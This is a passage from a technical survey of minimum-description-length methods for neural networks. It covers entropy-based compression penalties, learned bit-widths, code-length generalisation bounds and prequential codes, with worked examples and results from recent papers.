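Other researchers have built trainable substitutes for |H|, mostly to make networks smaller. Many use entropy. If the weights take only a few values, and the sender and receiver know how often each value occurs, a value with frequency p takes −log2 p bits. In a group of 1,000 weights with 900 zeros, 50 ones and 50 minus ones, each zero takes 0.15 bits and each other weight takes 4.3, for a total of 569. Shaw and colleagues' mixture gives the same length when its peaks shrink to points. Under this code, a value is simpler the more common it is in the network. If all 1,000 weights are 0.02234, they take no bits beyond the table of values, while the fraction code uses 57 bits for each.

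The frequencies jump when a weight moves from one value to another, so the entropy has no useful gradient. *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues, 2018) starts from the MDL principle and replaces the entropy with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can minimise. The method made an image network 71 times smaller. Deleting weights and reducing the number of distinct values are both special cases of lowering the entropy, so a single penalty encourages both.

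Two papers use the same idea in different ways. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) adds the expected code length of the rounded weights, multiplied by a coefficient, to the task loss. Training minimises a differentiable stand-in for that length, and the paper then measures the size of the actual file, including all the side information a decoder needs. *Float8@2bits* (2026) works on trained networks and uses no data. It minimises a smooth substitute for the entropy while keeping the weights close to their original values. The substitute includes an L1 penalty, which is a practical way to lower the code length even though it does not measure that length.

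Another approach is to learn how many bits each part of the network gets. Kang and Ryu (2026), in *Differentiable Bit-Widths*, split every weight matrix of a language model into a sum of simple components and give each component a whole number of bits, where zero bits means deletion. Rounding to a whole number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they compute gradients as if the slope were 1, using the straight-through estimator common in such methods.

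Kang and Ryu point out that gradients push every bit-width upwards, because more precision always reduces the error. They therefore fix a total budget, so that giving one component more bits leaves fewer for the others. At 1.61 bits per weight, a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights averaged 49.0% on eight language tasks, compared with 41.1% for an earlier method at the same size and 63.1% for the original model at 16 bits. In an MDL objective, the |H| term would limit the bit-widths instead, since an extra bit would lower the total description length only if it improved the fit by more than one bit.

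*CoDeQ* (Wenshøj, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) penalises size. It trains the weights together with their bit-widths and the width of a zone around zero in which weights become exactly zero, and a single coefficient controls the compression. A small vision Transformer kept its full accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 8% of the original number of single-bit operations. *Optimizing Deep Neural Networks using Safety-Guided Self Compression* (2025) also penalises the average number of bits. *Quantization-Aware Regularizers for Deep Neural Networks Compression* (2026) adds terms that pull each layer's weights into clusters during ordinary training, and also learns the cluster values.

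These results show that gradient descent can lower realistic code lengths in large networks. They provide little evidence on whether a shorter code makes a network generalise better, because the experiments measure how much accuracy a network keeps at a given size. The coefficient is also usually chosen to reach a target size, so the objective, like that of Ullrich and colleagues, is not a message length. Shaw and colleagues conclude that compression methods have not yet produced an MDL regulariser that reliably improves generalisation.

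Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, come closer to using description length for learning. Their networks have an adjustable function on every connection, built from terms such as sin x, 1/x and flexible curves. Random gates switch the terms on or off, as in the L0 method of Louizos and colleagues, and the objective adds the Bayesian information criterion's penalty for each term expected to be active. The resulting models were often far smaller, with competitive accuracy. They say that their objective is not a complete description-length code, and they leave its coefficient adjustable.

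Visual puzzles provide the most direct evidence that gradient descent on a description length can find general rules. In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-1 collection, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) train a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle, with no other data, to minimise that puzzle's description length. This method solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The failure on parity therefore does not extend to every objective of this kind, though the network's design surely contributes to the result as well.

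One can also avoid writing out a code for the weights. Blier and Ollivier suspected that the length of their prequential code, which transmits no weights, contains the description length of the final network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this. Apart from a correction term, the prequential code length minus the trained network's loss on the data is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, under a code derived from the training procedure. In this code, weights are simple if the same procedure would often produce them from the same inputs with other labels. The choice of training procedure therefore replaces the choice of a grid or mixture. Because the bound requires a complete training run, it can be used to measure a trained network but not as a penalty during training.

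## What a short description guarantees about new data

If a network has a short code and fits enough training data, it will probably predict new data from the same source well. This guarantee holds for any weight code, and so for any prior over the weights, that people fix before they see the data.

### Counting the short networks

Suppose n examples come independently from one source, and a network with a k-bit code labels all of them correctly. Its true error rate could still be high if it was lucky. The proof shows that this much luck is improbable:

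1. A network with error rate p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn).
2. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^k networks have codes of k bits or less.
3. The probability that even one of them has an error rate above ε and still gets everything right is therefore at most 2^k × e^(−εn).
4. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

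Suppose a network classifies all n training examples correctly, and its weights take L bits to describe in a prefix-free code chosen before seeing the data. If the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's error rate on new data is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a code of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, so the error rate is at most 0.7%. Lowering δ to one in a million adds only 9.2 to the numerator.

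Yang and colleagues give a version that doesn't require choosing k in advance. Each network gets its own failure probability, δ × 2^−|H|, and by the Kraft inequality these add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the formula then holds for all networks at once, so it doesn't matter how the search found the one it returned.

Step 1 rounds the probability up. Without the rounding, the bound is

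ε = 1 − 2^(−(k + log2(1/δ))/n)

If the labels are binary and the network's code is as long as the labels, the bound is slightly more than one half, which is no better than guessing. With δ = 0.01, the bound beats guessing once the code is 7 bits shorter than the labels, so it is informative only when the network compresses the labels.

Networks that make some training errors need a different formula. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, use one that limits how far the true error rate q can lie from the training error rate r:

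r log2(r/q) + (1 − r) log2((1 − r)/(1 − q)) ≤ (|H| + log2((n + 1)/δ)) / n

The table applies it to the three models of 1,000 noisy labels from the beginning, with δ = 0.01 and the inputs treated as a random sample.

| Model | Bits for the model | Training error | True error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,002 | 0% | 51% |
| Rule with noise | 13 | 5% | 11% |
| Rule with a list of exceptions | 516 | 0% | 31% |

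The order is the same as for total description length, but the bound can be loose. On new inputs, the rule with exceptions makes the same predictions as the noisy rule, and both are wrong about 5% of the time.

When training errors are common, the gap between training and true error shrinks only as the square root of k/n. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this slower rate to AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly check their models on the same validation set. If the validation data can influence the final model only through a message from a list fixed in advance, there are at most as many possible models as messages on the list. For a 1,000-bit message and 100,000 validation examples, the true error exceeds the validation error by at most 5.9 percentage points, again with δ = 0.01, even if the final model has billions of weights.

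### Any code, if chosen beforehand

The count in step 2 is valid only if the list of short networks is fixed before the examples are drawn. Otherwise one could train a network to memorise 100,000 random labels, then choose a code that describes this network in one bit. The formula would put its error rate below 0.006%, but on new random labels it would be 50%. One can still choose the code afterwards if the message specifies which code was chosen, which adds 10 bits when 1,024 candidate codes were agreed in advance.

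The bound holds even if the code reflects false assumptions about the world. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that one can evaluate the bound with any prior, including one that did not generate the true solution. Even a code that assigned lengths to networks at random would give a valid bound, but it would be useless because the networks that fit the data would almost certainly have long codes.

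The hand-built LSTM for a's and b's shows how much the choice of code matters. Its weights take about 1,300 bits under the fraction code. Under the Gaussian code of width 1 on a grid of 1/1,024, they take about 292,000, mostly for the weights of 127 and 254. If the network made no mistakes on 100,000 randomly drawn strings, the fraction code would guarantee an error rate below 1%. With the Gaussian code, the first formula would give an upper limit of 202%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For a network of arbitrary weights between −1 and 1, the Gaussian code is shorter, at 11 or 12 bits per weight against about 38 for the fraction code.

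*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) includes the plain code for a large language model, which uses b bits for each of N weights. With 7 billion weights at 16 bits, that is 112 billion bits, far too many for any fine-tuning dataset to give a useful guarantee. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore describes only the change from the pre-trained model, and restricts that change to very few parameters. If 1,000 numbers of 4 bits each specify the change, and the resulting model gets all 100,000 training examples right, its error rate on new data is at most 2.8%.

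*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the same method for models that grade other models' answers. The sender and receiver already share the frozen base model as part of the decoder, so its weights add nothing to |H|. Leaving them out is valid only if the pre-training data did not include the examples used for the bound.

### Inputs from another source

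The error rate p in step 1 is the error rate on the distribution that supplied the training examples. A network can have p = 0 on that distribution and fail everywhere else, so the bound does not cover inputs from another distribution.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, the task is to accept strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, and the training set is every string of up to four symbols. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that counts. MDL would then choose it, even though it wrongly rejects every longer string of this form. If the training strings have up to 100 symbols, a rule that lists the accepted strings needs 50 entries, while the counting rule stays the same length, so MDL should switch to counting.

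They also trained Transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 10. One network read the whole record of the calculation so far, and another read only the subproblem it was working on. The training records had at most 595 tokens. On new records within this limit, both networks were right at least 99.6% of the time. On records 1.5 to 2 times as long as this limit, the network that read everything fell to 14.2%, while the one that read only the subproblem still scored 99.6%.

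In a further test, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the answer during training. The network that read the whole record scored 100% on new examples where the two still matched. When Yang and colleagues removed this match, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and in 92.7% of cases it gave the value it had learned to copy.

A preference for short descriptions can therefore cause this kind of failure, because copying may take fewer bits than calculating. The bound does not guarantee the counting networks' success on strings longer than any in training. That success depended on a code that gave counting a shorter description than the alternatives.

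### The weight on |H|

Norm penalties have a coefficient to tune, but in the MDL objective both terms are in bits, so |H| has a coefficient of 1. This value gives the shortest message, but not always the best predictions on new data.

Zhu and Srebro construct a case where MDL fails to choose the better predictor. One predictor has a three-bit code and is wrong 10% of the time. The others form an infinite list, each wrong 27% of the time, with independent errors. With 10,000 examples, stating which labels the good predictor gets wrong takes about 4,680 bits. But among roughly the first 2^4,540 bad predictors, one probably gets every example right by luck, and giving its position in the list takes about 4,570 bits. MDL therefore chooses the lucky predictor. More data doesn't help, because both code lengths grow in proportion to the number of examples.

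They prove that this is essentially the worst that can happen. If the best simple predictor has error rate L, the error rate of MDL with a coefficient of 1 tends to at most

1 − 2^(−H(L))

where H(L) = −L log2 L − (1 − L) log2(1 − L). For L = 10%, the limit is 28%. A coefficient that grows like √n removes the problem, and the error rate then approaches that of the best simple predictor. One that grows faster than 10n can cause underfitting, since the simplest predictor may win whatever the data show.

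The construction depends on errors that are not really noise, because combining many of the bad predictors would predict the labels better. If the labels follow a simple rule except for purely random flips, a coefficient of 1 does reach the best error rate as the amount of data grows, though no single rate of convergence holds for every prior and source.

Coefficients below 1 are riskier. At 0.5, the worst case is no better than guessing when the best predictor is wrong at least 11% of the time. At 0.005, the value that Ullrich and colleagues used to compress networks, the same is true from an error rate of 0.04%. Their networks did far better than that, so the worst case isn't typical.

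### When the search stops early

These results assume that the search finds the minimum, which it rarely does for neural networks. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the search only comes close. Their predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, picks a model whose score, λ|H| + |D:H|, is close to the lowest possible. They assume that the true source is one of the available models, and they measure error by the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence.

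If the score is always within C bits of the minimum and λ is at least 1, the expected total error is finite, so the error at each step tends to zero. It is at most

336 × λ × 2^(C/λ) × 2^K

where K is the code length of the true source. At λ = 1, every extra bit of slack doubles the bound, and 20 bits multiply it by about a million. At λ = 10, the two factors containing λ come to only 40 for the same slack. Li and colleagues show that this dependence on λ and C is close to the best possible.

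The guarantee disappears when λ is below 1. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times. The model "fair coin" encodes the data in 1,000 bits. Another model copies the observed tosses into its own description and makes a definite prediction for the next one. It needs a little over 1,000 bits for its description and none for the data. With λ = 0.9, the copying model has the better score, about 900, although its prediction for the next toss is worthless. With λ = 1, its score is worse by the few bits it needs to mark where the copied tosses end. This difference grows slowly with the number of tosses and eventually exceeds any fixed C.

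A search that only gets within a constant factor of the minimum description length has no such guarantee at any λ. Suppose it may exceed the minimum by 1%. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, it can then return a description about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest. A model of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time needs only about 725 bits more than the fair model, so the search may return it. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of tosses, so the search may keep returning the biased model however much data it gets.

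For networks, C can be very large. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, the message for the trained Transformer was about 2.8 million bits longer than the message for the network with hand-set weights, and a bound with a factor of 2^2,800,000 is too loose to guarantee anything. The theorem shows why small search errors do little harm when the coefficient is 1, but current training methods produce large errors.

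### Sending the data in order

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier measured how well different codes compress the labels of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Variational codes add noise to each weight and count only the precision the weight needs. Blier and Ollivier expected these codes to do well because training with one directly minimises the message length.

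| Code | MNIST, bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Compressed network, weights only | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The variational code compressed the labels, but it took about five times as many bits as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as many on CIFAR-10. (The paper's text gives slightly worse variational results than its table, including 24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy on MNIST.) The variational code's shortest totals came from small networks, which predicted much worse on CIFAR-10. Someone relying on that code would have concluded that the networks with the best predictions could not compress their data at all.

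Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational code did so badly. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since Gaussians of various widths gave similar results. The search may have missed the minimum, or independent noise on each weight may be a poor way to describe the good settings. Even an exact Bayesian code, which averages over all weight settings, might be longer than the prequential one.

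The prequential code also has a weakness. A large network predicts badly when it has seen little data, and those early predictions lengthen the code. On CIFAR-10, the best network tested encoded new labels in fewer bits than using no network after 1,000 images, but its total code length did not catch up until 5,000. Switching between models as the data accumulate reduces this extra length.

The prequential code encodes each block of labels before the network trains on it. Its length is therefore the sum of the network's losses on unseen examples, and it is short because the network generalises at every stage. These results show that networks that generalise also compress the labels, but they don't show that compression causes them to generalise.

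### What the regret says about the weights

Once the receiver has all the labels, both parties can train the same final network. That network would have encoded the labels in |D:H| bits. The regret is the prequential length minus this number, and these extra bits seem to be needed because the receiver doesn't have the weights at the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the regret as the area under the loss curve and above its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it to estimate the model's length, but calls the approach "not rigorous".

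Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the final network's expected code length on new data. If a network memorises 60,000 random digit labels, the regret is about 199,000 bits, because the weights hold all the labels. But their measure is near zero, because the memorised labels don't help predict the labels of new examples.

The theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* shows that the regret does limit the length of the weights under a code derived from the training procedure. Take a training procedure without randomness, and imagine drawing new labels for the same inputs from their true distribution. Let T be the probability that training then ends at the same weights. The code gives these weights a length of −log2 T. The proof has three steps:

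1. By Bayes' rule, −log2 T equals −log2 of the true probability of the labels, plus log2 of the probability that these were the labels, given the weights.
2. The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the labels at least the second of these probabilities. That term is then at most −|D:H|.
3. On average, no code for the labels is shorter than −log2 of their true probability, so the first term is on average at most the prequential length.

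The average code length of the weights is therefore at most the average regret. If training is random, the same bound holds for the information the weights carry about the labels. The assumption in step 2 fails for networks that underfit, and nobody can check it directly for a realistic training procedure.

This is much weaker than having a short |H| under the fraction code. The sender and receiver could not use the code, because T depends on the true distribution of the labels. If the images completely determined their labels, every new draw would give the same labels and the same weights, so the weights would take 0 bits however complex they were.

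The paper also derives a bound on test errors, but the bound never rules out a network that gets every test example wrong. Because the code depends on which inputs were in the training set, the description has to include the split into training and test examples, which takes about 39,000 bits for 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples. The bound can then exclude only events with a probability below 2^−39,000. If a network is wrong on exactly 10,000 of the 60,000 examples, the probability that all its errors land in the test set is about 2^−39,000. The version of the bound for random training has the same defect.

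In experiments with 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the regret's correlation with the gap was also above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any code length.

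The paper answers yes to the question in its title, for networks that nearly fit their training data. The correlation supports this answer less than it appears to, because the regret and the generalisation gap both subtract the same final training loss from a measure of loss on unseen data. For the regret, that measure is the sum of losses on unseen blocks, and for the gap it is the loss on test data. The two would probably be correlated even if neither measured the code length of the weights. The counting argument supports the answer more strongly, but only for networks that are short under a code fixed in advance.
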